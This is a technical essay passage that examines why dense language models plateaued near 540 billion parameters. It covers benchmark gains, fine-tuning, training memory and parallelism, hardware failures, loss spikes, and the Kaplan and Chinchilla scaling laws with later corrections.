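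Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge a weak point in this hypothesis. If a large jump in model size produces a gap, other jumps should have done the same. Word2Vec, a system from the early 2010s that represents words as lists of numbers, was ten times larger than the language models before it, as GPT-3 was, but no gap followed. They reply that the 2020 jump was different because it significantly raised the cost of training and because researchers by then had scaling laws, which predicted that larger models would perform better. Word2Vec is arguably a poor comparison anyway, since it works so differently from most of the other systems that Villalobos and colleagues exclude it from their growth trend as an outlier. But GPT-3 is then the only clear case of the effect, and one case is not enough to confirm it.

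The hypothesis concerns the minimum size of the large models, but it can be extended to the maximum. If developers are rewarded for beating GPT-3, the sensible choice is the cheapest model that does so, and any further parameters are wasted. Developers who reasoned this way would build models clustered just above GPT-3's size, as Jurassic-1, PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA were.

MT-NLG and PaLM do not fit, since each was three times the size of GPT-3. NVIDIA and Microsoft probably had another motive for building MT-NLG. NVIDIA sells the chips and Microsoft rents them out, so a record-sized model was good advertising for both, whatever it scored. That motive would have favoured going from 530 billion parameters to a trillion, which makes the absence of a successor harder to explain.

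The test scores offered little incentive to build a larger model. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* claims "new state-of-the-art results" in its abstract, but the model beat GPT-3 only narrowly on some well-known tests. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, MT-NLG scored 87.2% to GPT-3's 86.4% when the prompt included solved examples. On PIQA, which asks for the better of two ways to do an everyday physical task, the scores were 83.2% and 82.8%. Microsoft and NVIDIA had used three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and 2.7 times the compute, and their model made about 6% fewer errors on LAMBADA and 2% fewer on PIQA.

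Small gains were to be expected, because tripling the parameters lowers the prediction error by about 8% on the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, and MT-NLG had slightly less training text than GPT-3. Two tests are also a narrow basis for judging a model, especially when GPT-3 already did well on them. But a Microsoft manager considering in late 2021 whether to pay for another doubling would have had these results to go by, and they gave little reason to expect a large improvement.

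Lohn found the same diminishing returns in OpenAI's data on GPT-4. He converted compute into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million, and looked at how often a model's attempt to solve a programming problem succeeded. The success rate was about 64% for a $10 million model and 74% for a $100 million model. Extending the curve to $1 trillion gave just over 91%. A system that adapted GPT-4 for programming without making it larger held the record at the time, 94.4% on a somewhat broader set of problems.

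### Cheaper improvements

A developer that already had a large model could often get more from training it further than from starting again with a bigger one. Lohn and Musser suggested this in early 2022 as a reason GPT-4 was slow to arrive. They wrote that OpenAI seemed to have turned from building a larger model to adapting GPT-3 for products that could make money, such as Codex, which writes computer code. This further training, called fine-tuning, takes far less computing time than the original training. Villalobos and colleagues list Codex below the parameter gap, with the record for generating code.

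In January 2022, OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models fine-tuned on answers written by people and then on people's rankings of the models' own answers. Human raters preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The original had learned to continue text, so it might follow a question with more questions, and fine-tuning corrected this. The raters' preference doesn't show that the small model knew as much as the large one. But users of OpenAI's API wanted their instructions followed, and fine-tuning improved the output for them more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

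Google did something similar with PaLM. In June 2022 it presented Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical and scientific text. In October it followed with Flan-PaLM, which was fine-tuned on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions, and U-PaLM, which was briefly trained further on a different exercise, in which the model also fills in missing passages. Google put the extra compute for U-PaLM at about 0.1% of what PaLM had taken. All three came in a version with 540 billion parameters, so Google could publish three sets of improved results in 2022 without increasing the size of its largest model.

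Matching GPT-3 also became cheaper. By January 2023, MosaicML was offering to train a 30-billion-parameter model of GPT-3's quality for about $450,000, according to Patel. A team that wanted only to equal GPT-3 no longer had to build a model near its size, so the pressure that Villalobos and colleagues describe was also weakening at the lower end of the range.

A company can fine-tune a larger model too, but fine-tuning and training larger models compete for the same researchers and chips, and in 2022 fine-tuning offered a quicker return. That could explain why a company would postpone its next large model, but it doesn't explain well why the company would build one of the same size once it had the money. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about eight times as much compute for GPT-4 as Google had for PaLM. That would have been enough to train a dense model with more than ten trillion parameters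 on 300 billion tokens.

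## Memory, networks and failures in large training runs

A company that can pay for the computation still has to fit the model into its chips' memory and keep thousands of chips working together for months. Most of the evidence from 2021 suggests that this was feasible for a dense model of about a trillion parameters, because NVIDIA already had the memory and network for such a model six months before MT-NLG appeared. Fear of a breakdown partway through training is harder to rule out as a reason developers held back.

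### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Storing a finished parameter usually takes two bytes, but training it takes about eight times as much memory, as *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) explains. Developers of large models train in mixed precision, which means the chips do most of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers (two bytes each) for speed and use 32-bit numbers (four bytes each) where accuracy matters. A 16-bit number holds only about three significant digits, so adding a very small correction to it often changes nothing. The training software therefore applies its corrections to a second, 32-bit copy of each parameter, which takes up some of the extra memory.

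The usual algorithm for calculating these corrections is called Adam. Each training step produces a gradient for every parameter, a number that gives the direction and strength of the parameter's effect on the error. Adam keeps a running average of a parameter's recent gradients and another of their squares, and uses the two to decide how far to move the parameter. Both averages need 32 bits. The total is

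2 (parameter) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (32-bit copy) + 4 + 4 (Adam's two averages) = 16 bytes

The 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 thus take up 3 GB when stored and 24 GB in training. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* counts 20 bytes per parameter, because it also includes a 32-bit copy of the gradient. The table gives the minimum number of 80 GB A100s, the larger version of the chip, needed to hold a model in training by each count.

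| Parameters | Memory at 16 bytes | Chips at 16 bytes | Chips at 20 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.32 TB | 4 | 5 |
| 530 billion | 8.5 TB | 106 | 133 |
| 1 trillion | 16 TB | 200 | 250 |
| 10 trillion | 160 TB | 2,000 | 2,500 |

These minimums leave no room for activations, the intermediate results that the chips reuse when they work backwards through the layers. Even if the chips kept only the activations at the boundaries between layers and recalculated the others, MT-NLG would need 16.9 TB for one batch, the set of text passages processed between two updates. That is twice the memory of the parameters and everything attached to them. Microsoft and NVIDIA avoided this by processing the batch in micro-batches and adding up the gradients. A micro-batch of one passage needs 8.8 GB.

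The largest developers had plenty of total memory. NVIDIA's Selene supercomputer had 4,480 A100s with a total of 358 TB, 22 times what a trillion-parameter model needs at 16 bytes per parameter. But each chip has only 80 GB, so developers have to split the model across many chips, which must constantly exchange results.

### Ways to divide the work

Data parallelism splits each batch of text among chips that each hold a full copy of the model. After processing their shares, the chips average their gradients in a step called an all-reduce, so that all copies make the same update. According to the formula in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), each of N chips sends and receives 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients, or nearly twice their size when N is large. The chips do this only once per batch, so data parallelism wastes little time as long as each chip has enough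 text to process.

Data parallelism requires each chip to hold a full copy of the model, and Rajbhandari and colleagues found that a 32 GB chip ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters. The batch size also limits the number of chips. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) point out that GPT-3's batch had 1,536 passages, so data parallelism alone could have kept at most 1,536 chips busy. Developers can enlarge the batch, but beyond a certain point the model's quality suffers.

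ZeRO, which Rajbhandari and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps data parallelism but removes duplicate storage. It first divides the 12 bytes of 32-bit numbers among the N chips, which reduces the memory on each chip from 16 to 4 + 12/N bytes per parameter. Dividing the gradients too reduces it to 2 + 14/N, and dividing the parameters as well reduces it to 16/N. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips, these three steps reduce the memory per chip from 120 GB to 31.4, 16.6 and finally 1.9 GB.

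The first two reductions add no traffic, because an all-reduce already has two halves, one that adds up the gradients piece by piece and one that distributes the result, and ZeRO updates the parameters between them. Dividing the parameters increases traffic by 50%, because each chip must fetch every layer from the others twice per step, once for the prediction and once for the backward calculation.

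This extra traffic slows training much more when each chip has little text to process. Narayanan and colleagues trained a model of GPT-3's size with ZeRO alone and measured 144 trillion operations per second on each of 384 A100s, but only 44 trillion on each of 1,536, with the same batch. With their own combination of methods, the rate fell from 153 to 141 trillion. Most of the team worked at NVIDIA, which had a rival system to promote, and they did not test ZeRO combined with tensor parallelism. Meta combined the two for OPT-175B and reached 147 trillion operations per second on each of 992 A100s.

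Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. In the feed-forward part, for example, each of eight chips takes an eighth of the columns of the first grid of parameters and calculates an eighth of the expanded list. It then multiplies this by the matching eighth of the rows of the second grid, which gives a partial result for the whole output. An all-reduce adds the eight partial results. The attention part works in a similar way, so each layer needs two all-reduces for the prediction and two for the backward calculation. The chips repeat these for every micro-batch and must finish each one before starting the next part of the network.

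Tensor parallelism therefore needs very fast links, which exist inside a server but usually not between servers. On the machines that Rajbhandari and colleagues used, each link carried 300 GB per second inside a server but only 12.5 GB per second between servers. When they used tensor parallelism to run a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, the chips ran at less than 5% of their peak speed.

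Pipeline parallelism divides the stack of layers into stages. Each stage passes its activations to the next, which requires much less traffic, but a stage has nothing to do until the first micro-batch reaches it, and it is idle again once the last one has left. With p stages and m micro-batches, the share of time that the chips spend working is

m / (m + p − 1)

With four times as many micro-batches as stages, the chips are busy about 80% of the time. Narayanan and colleagues reduced the idle time by giving each chip several separate groups of layers instead of one. With v groups per chip, idle time shrinks by a factor of v, but traffic between stages grows by the same factor.

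### How Microsoft and NVIDIA laid out MT-NLG

MT-NLG has 105 layers, which Microsoft and NVIDIA divided into 35 pipeline stages of three layers each. Each stage ran on a server with eight A100s, which split every layer among them by tensor parallelism, so one copy of the model occupied 8 × 35 = 280 chips. Each chip held 1.9 billion parameters. At 20 bytes per parameter, these took up 38 GB, leaving a little over half of the chip's memory for activations and working space. Additional copies of the model each processed part of the batch (data parallelism).

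This layout keeps the heaviest traffic on the fastest links, which are inside each server. By Narayanan and colleagues' formulas, each of MT-NLG's chips sends about ten times as much data within its server, for tensor parallelism, as it sends to other servers, for pipeline parallelism.

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* reports that the speed per chip fell by 10%, from 126 to 113 trillion operations per second, when the system grew from 280 servers to 420. With 50% more chips, the system therefore processed a batch 35% faster. If each micro-batch is one passage, longer idle time accounts for a little over half of the loss in speed per chip. The 280 servers hold eight copies of the model, so a batch of 1,920 passages gives each copy 240 micro-batches, and the formula for pipelines puts the chips' working time at 88%. The 420 servers hold twelve copies with 160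 micro-batches each, which lowers the working time to 82%.

These speeds include the arithmetic for recalculating activations, which adds two operations per parameter and token to the six in C ≈ 6ND. Excluding this extra work, the chips achieved 27% to 30% of their peak speed, below the 50% assumed in the cost estimate above. Training on 270 billion tokens at these speeds would take 2.6 to 2.8 million chip-hours, which raises the estimate for MT-NLG from $2.3 million to about $4 million. The training would take just five to seven weeks if nothing went wrong.

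### The threshold near 20 billion parameters

If tensor parallelism works well only inside one server, a model too large for one server needs different software. Narayanan and colleagues put this limit at about 20 billion parameters for a server with eight 80 GB chips, and Rajbhandari and colleagues put it at 16 to 20 billion for an older server with sixteen 32 GB chips. Villalobos and colleagues propose this limit as a cause of the parameter gap, which begins at about the same size. A team that exceeds the limit has to rewrite much of its code and needs engineers who know how to do this. The work is the same whether the model has 25 billion parameters or 175 billion, which makes the smaller model a poor use of that effort.

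Villalobos and colleagues are confident that the threshold exists but not that it mattered much. They could not establish whether the fixed cost was high enough to explain the gap, and the practitioners they wrote to did not name it as a major factor in their decisions about size. Measurements by Narayanan and colleagues also show no loss of speed beyond the threshold:

| Parameters (billions) | Chips per copy | Total chips | Share of peak speed |
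|---|---|---|---|
| 18.4 | 8 | 256 | 43% |
| 39.1 | 16 | 512 | 44% |
| 76.1 | 32 | 1,024 | 45% |
| 145.6 | 64 | 1,536 | 47% |
| 310.1 | 128 | 1,920 | 50% |
| 529.6 | 280 | 2,520 | 52% |
| 1,008 | 512 | 3,072 | 52% |

The shares include recalculated activations, and they rise partly because larger models multiply larger matrices, which the chips handle more efficiently. NVIDIA published the software, so by 2021 other teams did not have to write all of it themselves. Five of the 14 large models that Villalobos and colleagues list ran on Google's TPUs, whose fast links connect far more than eight chips, so the eight-chip limit of a GPU server did not apply to them.

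Derek Jones had suggested another boundary, at about 50 billion parameters, where he thought a purpose-built supercomputer became cheaper than cloud hardware. Villalobos and colleagues reject this, because developers on both sides of the gap mostly used chips that cloud companies also rent out. Meta trained OPT-175B in Microsoft's cloud, according to the reference page *OPT-175B*.

The engineering threshold cannot explain why Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google stopped at about 540 billion parameters, because all three had crossed it by 2021. Once a team has done that fixed work, adding parameters takes comparatively little extra effort, which gives the team a reason to build a larger model.

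### A speed test with a trillion parameters

The last row of the table is the best evidence against a hardware limit. In April 2021, Narayanan and colleagues ran training steps on a model with 1.008 trillion parameters, using 3,072 of Selene's A100s. They divided its 128 layers into 64 stages, each on a server of eight chips, and the cluster held six copies. Each chip performed 163 trillion operations per second, 52% of its peak speed, or 39% without the recalculated activations. From this they estimated the length of a full training run:

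time ≈ 8 × tokens × parameters ÷ (chips × speed per chip)

The result for 450 billion tokens is 84 days, which is consistent with the three to four months Huang mentioned in his keynote the same month.

In 2019, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 of NVIDIA's older V100 chips but would probably take more than a year to train. Microsoft then showed that its software could run such a model, but Narayanan and colleagues estimated that training at the speed it achieved would take about 40 months. Faster chips, better software and larger clusters therefore did more than additional memory to make a trillion-parameter model practical.

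But Narayanan and colleagues trained this model only for enough steps to measure the speed. They reported no finished model, no test scores and no evidence that the loss would have kept falling for 84 days. Villalobos and colleagues still list the experiment among their large models, so at least one data point behind their flat trend line comes from a speed test.

Speed tests can also overstate training speed. Narayanan and colleagues also measured 163 trillion operations per second for a 530-billion-parameter model, but the system that Microsoft and NVIDIA built for MT-NLG reached only 113 to 126 trillion, probably partly because it used a smaller batch. At 121 trillion, the middle of the three speeds measured for MT-NLG, the trillion-parameter model would take 113 days to train instead of 84.

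The result also depends on an unusually good network. Selene connected its servers through 850 switches, and each server had eight network cards for traffic between the chips. During the test, traffic from averaging gradients reached about 13 TB per second across the cluster. Narayanan and colleagues warn that slower links would have reduced the speed, so few other developers could have repeated the test in 2021.

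### Chips that fail

Every step of a large training run needs all the chips, so the whole run stops when one of them breaks. Developers therefore save the model's state at intervals. After a failure, they replace the faulty server and resume from the last checkpoint.

Meta's account of training OPT-175B is the most detailed from this period. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months and estimates that there were more than 70 automatic ones, which together make about one interruption every 14 hours. Meta had to remove over 100 servers from the run, which needed only 124 at a time.

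The page *OPT-175B* estimates how much time was lost this way. It divides the about 33 days of computing that the model needed by the 56 to 63 days that training took, and finds that the cluster was doing useful work for 52% to 59% of the period. The calculation assumes that the chips always ran at the highest speed Meta reported, so the true share was probably somewhat higher.

Meta seems to have been unlucky with OPT-175B, or to have trained it on an immature cluster. BLOOM, a model of the same size, had only one or two chip failures a week on 384 A100s, according to BigScience's paper. Spare servers took over automatically, and the longest interruptions, of 5 to 10 hours, came from a software bug and a lack of disk space. OPT-175B had roughly three times as many interruptions per chip per day. A later Meta model, Llama 3 405B, had 419 failures in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or one every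 three hours, according to sam.onl (2026). Its failure rate per chip was close to BLOOM's, and Meta's software recovered from 99% of the failures automatically. These accounts may not all define a failure in the same way, so the comparison is rough.

Larger models also have larger checkpoints. The checkpoint for NVIDIA's trillion-parameter test was 13.8 TB, but saving it takes only about 50 seconds at the speed that Narayanan and colleagues measured. Hardware failures therefore only delayed training and required engineers to be on call at night. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* reaches a similar conclusion for much larger clusters, provided that developers keep checkpoints in the chips' memory.

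### Models that stop learning

Training can fail even when the hardware works. The loss, which should fall slowly, sometimes jumps and may not come down again. Zhang and colleagues had this problem repeatedly with OPT-175B. Their main remedy was to return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a lower learning rate, which means smaller corrections to the parameters. They also tried replacing Adam with a simpler algorithm, but the model soon stopped improving and they switched back. Before the run, they had removed parts of their training text that seemed to cause such jumps in a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

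*Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that draws on the logbook, reports that Meta had already abandoned one full-scale attempt. Live monitoring had revealed major problems in run 11, so the team started a new series with run 12. The notes add that the model was so large that there was no time to try many settings.

Microsoft and NVIDIA call stability a "fundamental challenge" for models of MT-NLG's size. They chose the learning rate by extrapolating from the rates OpenAI used for the different sizes of GPT-3. The model failed to learn when its initial random parameters had too wide a spread. They also changed one of Adam's settings to reduce spikes in the loss.

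Google's PaLM paper reports about 20 spikes in the training loss of the largest version, at irregular intervals and sometimes late in the run. The smaller versions had no such spikes. Each time, the team restarted from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches, after which the spike did not return. The text in those batches did not cause the spikes by itself, because training on the same batches from a different checkpoint produced no spike.

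This last observation is the best argument that instability discouraged developers from building larger models. If a problem appears only at full size, developers can study it only in expensive full-size runs, and Google had a remedy but no full explanation. But BLOOM recovered quickly from its only spike, and MT-NLG and PaLM were both finished despite their problems. No developer publicly reported a dense trillion-parameter model that failed in training during these years, though this is weak evidence that none did, since companies seldom publish their failures.

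### How long a real run would have taken

At MT-NLG's speed per chip, 3,072 A100s would need roughly 113 days of computing to train a trillion-parameter model on 450 billion tokens. If they lost as much time as Meta's cluster did, the run would take six to seven months. This cluster would be three times the size of Meta's and might lose more time, but a failure rate like BLOOM's would shorten the run considerably. A run that began in April 2021, when NVIDIA published its speed test, could have finished around the end of that year.

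Training the trillion-parameter model takes only 8% more arithmetic than training PaLM did, and Google completed the PaLM run. Its cluster could therefore have completed the larger run too.

Hardware was a barrier for most other developers. Training the trillion-parameter model on Meta's 992 chips would take 260 days at the full per-chip speed of NVIDIA's test, and well over a year with interruptions like OPT-175B's. This helps explain why so many models stayed near GPT-3's size, but not why the two largest projects had no larger successor.

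The barrier also depends on the amount of text. Training this model on the 20 trillion tokens that the revised scaling law recommends would take ten years, instead of the 84 days NVIDIA estimated.

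## Fewer parameters and more data: the revised scaling laws

In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind reported that the largest language models had several times too many parameters for the compute spent on them. The researchers recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter, while those models had used fewer than two. This finding is the best single explanation for why no larger dense model followed PaLM, but it came too late to explain the slow growth before MT-NLG.

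### Two answers to one question

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between parameters and text. By C ≈ 6ND, a model with twice as many parameters gets half as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the size with the lowest loss grows with compute as

N ∝ C^0.73

and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found exponents of about 0.5 for both. By their law, ten times the compute calls for 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens.

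The optimal model sizes predicted by the two laws diverge as compute grows. For 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated an optimal size of 2.86 billion parameters, while Kaplan's law gives 4.68 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. At PaLM's compute, which is about 2,500 times as much, the predicted sizes differ by a factor of ten.

Kaplan and colleagues had expected their law to fail at some point. The amount of text it called for grew so slowly with compute that it would eventually be too small to reach the loss they predicted. They calculated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaFLOPS-days and a trillion parameters, and warned that both values could be ten times higher or lower. MT-NLG took about 10,000 petaFLOPS-days to train, so Microsoft and NVIDIA were working at a scale where the law might already fail.

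### Deriving the best size from the loss

Hoffmann and colleagues describe the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens by the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the loss from having too little text. The constants A, B, α and β come from experiments.

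With fixed compute, D equals C/6N, so the formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the parameter term shrinks and the text term grows. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel out, which means that the derivative with respect to N is zero. This gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Replacing D with C/6N again and solving for N gives the best size:

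N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The exponent of C depends only on α and β. If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, and parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. The best number of tokens per parameter is then (B/A)^(1/α) at every scale. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), this ratio is 20 when α is about 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A.

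### Three ways to measure it

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the exponents from these runs in three ways.

In one method, the team trained each model size for four different lengths and recorded how the loss fell as the run used more compute. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which model had the lowest loss. A line through these models gave an exponent of 0.50 for both parameters and tokens.

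For a more direct test, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes with each, using more text for the smaller models. Plotted against model size, the final losses for each budget form a valley, with the best size at the bottom. The nine low points gave exponents of 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for training data.

Finally, they fitted the loss formula to the final losses of all these runs. This gave exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens, favouring somewhat smaller models than the other methods did.

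All three estimates are extrapolations. DeepMind had trained Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model, with about 190 times as much compute as the largest of the nine budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight bend in their data, which suggested that the best model size at large budgets might be even smaller than they predicted.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues' results put the best size for Gopher's compute at 40 to 70 billion parameters. They chose the upper end and trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher has four times as many parameters but was trained on 300 billion tokens. The two runs took about the same compute, though by the approximation C ≈ 6ND Chinchilla's took 17% more.

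The table gives the percentage of correct answers on several tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. BIG-bench is a large collection of varied tasks, and the team used 62 of them. Winogrande tests common sense, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions. The LAMBADA, PIQA, Winogrande and BoolQ scores are for prompts without solved examples.

| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) | MT-NLG (530 billion) |
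|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 | – |
| BIG-bench | 65.1 | 54.4 | – | – |
| LAMBADA | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| PIQA | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| Winogrande | 74.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 79.3 | 60.5 | 78.2 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse on four. Its average also exceeded the 63.4% that 73 forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023, more than a year later. The extra text made no difference on PIQA, where all four models scored almost the same.

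The comparison with MT-NLG mattered most for anyone planning a larger model. Chinchilla had less than a seventh of MT-NLG's parameters and used about two thirds as much training compute, but it matched or beat MT-NLG on nearly every test run on both.

Two things complicate the comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, so it was more likely to have seen some of the test questions. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on tests of plain text prediction, where they thought this risk was greatest. They also switched the training algorithm from Adam to a variant called AdamW and kept a more precise copy of the parameters. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, these changes alone clearly lowered the loss. Some of Chinchilla's advantage therefore came from these changes, and the team did not train a large model that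 would have separated their effect from that of size.

### How oversized the record models were

With 20 tokens per parameter, D equals 20N, and the compute formula becomes

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

The best size is therefore the square root of C/120. The table compares the actual sizes of four models with the best sizes for their compute under each law. Kaplan's law applies to idealized training with very small batches, which takes about half the compute of a practical run, so the Kaplan column uses half of each model's compute.

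| Model | Actual parameters (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Best size by Kaplan's law (billions) | Best size at 20 tokens per parameter (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 1.7 | 310 | 51 |
| Gopher | 280 | 1.1 | 440 | 65 |
| MT-NLG | 530 | 0.5 | 650 | 85 |
| PaLM | 540 | 1.4 | 1,430 | 145 |

None of the four developers had built a model as large as Kaplan's law suggested for its compute. MT-NLG came closest. PaLM was less than half the size the law gives, because Google trained it on 780 billion tokens instead of about 295 billion. By the revised law, PaLM was still 3.7 times too large.

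For 540 billion parameters to be the best size, Google would have needed 10.8 trillion training tokens and 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 14 times the compute it used. Hoffmann and colleagues' table gives nearly the same result, 3.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 520 billion parameters.

The loss formula can also be used to estimate what a developer would have gained by ignoring the new law. The next table breaks down the predicted loss above the floor E, using constants that Epoch AI later corrected. The last row is the trillion-parameter model that would have been cheap to train in 2021.

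| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss from too few parameters | Loss from too little text | Total above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.182 |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 |
| MT-NLG | 8.6 × 10²³ | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.178 |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.040 | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.032 | 0.132 | 0.164 |

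The trillion-parameter model would have taken three times as much compute as Chinchilla and still predicted text less well. Most of MT-NLG's avoidable loss came from too little training text, which adding parameters could not fix. By the same formula, Microsoft and NVIDIA could have matched MT-NLG's loss with about a third of its compute, and Google could have matched PaLM's with about 60%. These figures are rough because the formula's constants come from DeepMind's text and tokenizer.

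### When a larger dense model would have made sense

By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, 67 times as much as for GPT-3. The two models were released 34 months apart, so compute grew about 4.4-fold a year. At that rate, a developer starting from PaLM's compute could have expected to reach 14 times as much, or 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around January 2024. Threefold annual growth would have moved the date to late summer 2024, and fivefold growth to the end of 2023.

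Under the revised law, the optimal dense model for even GPT-4's compute has about 420 billion parameters, fewer than PaLM's 540 billion. Lohn similarly calculated a range of 369 to 520 billion from GPT-4's reported cost of $100 million. A developer who accepted the law therefore had no reason to train a dense model larger than PaLM before March 2023.

The switch from Kaplan's law to the revised one also had a one-time effect on model size. For a developer with PaLM's compute, it would have cut the planned model from 1.4 trillion parameters to 145 billion. After this cut, model sizes should grow again, but only with the square root of compute, or about 2.1-fold a year if compute grows 4.4-fold. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, lists the switch among the causes of a later fall in model sizes and says that it cannot keep making models smaller. Developers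 also have a reason to train models even smaller than the revised law suggests, because smaller models cost less to serve.

### Why Kaplan's law was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had planned nearly all their runs for about 130 billion tokens and used the losses partway through to estimate how shorter runs would perform. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than in a run planned to end there. Two later studies found that this explains little of the gap.

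Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed the suspected errors one by one. They analysed over 900 training runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before correcting for batch size, which lowered it to 0.73. The table shows the results on one of their two collections of web text.

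| Change to the experiment | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the arithmetic of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate over each run's planned length | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's final list of numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer's arithmetic out of their estimate of compute. The omission matters little in a large model, but in the smallest models Porian and colleagues trained, it misses about 90% of the computation.

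The warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. For a small model, this could be longer than the optimal length of the entire training run. Small models therefore seemed to need more text than they did, and the optimal number of tokens seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it really does. The batch size caused a similar problem, because at half a million tokens per batch, a small model received only a few hundred weight updates.

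Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a related conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter counts had excluded the table that translates tokens into lists of numbers. This table holds about 0.3% of the parameters in GPT-3, but half of them in a 20-million-parameter model proportioned like DeepMind's. Leaving it out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to rise faster with compute.

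To test this, Pearce and Song used the loss formula from the Chinchilla study to calculate the exponent Kaplan and colleagues would have found with their range of model sizes and their way of counting parameters. The result was 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding table. Changing the learning-rate schedule had much less effect.

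The studies differ on how much each error matters, but in both the problem comes from very small models. Kaplan and colleagues measured a trend on models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, many of them far smaller, and developers then applied it to models a hundred times larger. An error that disappears in large models had skewed the slope of the trend, and extrapolating that far magnified the effect.

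### Errors in the Chinchilla study

The Chinchilla study also contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published loss formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the Chinchilla paper's charts and refitted the formula.

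| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

With the new constants, the exponent for parameters is 0.51 instead of 0.46, and the best ratio is about 20. The formula now agrees with the other two methods. The DeepMind team confirmed that their fitting software had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the errors so small that the software stopped before finding the best constants. The paper had also rounded β from 0.285 to 0.28, which changes the text term by about 13% for a typical run.

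The same fault made the margin of error far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their own constants are also uncertain, especially B, whose standard error is more than half its value.

For Gopher's compute, the faulty formula gave a best size even smaller than Chinchilla. The correction only brought it back to about 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't strengthen the case for larger models.

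### How firm the ratio of 20 is

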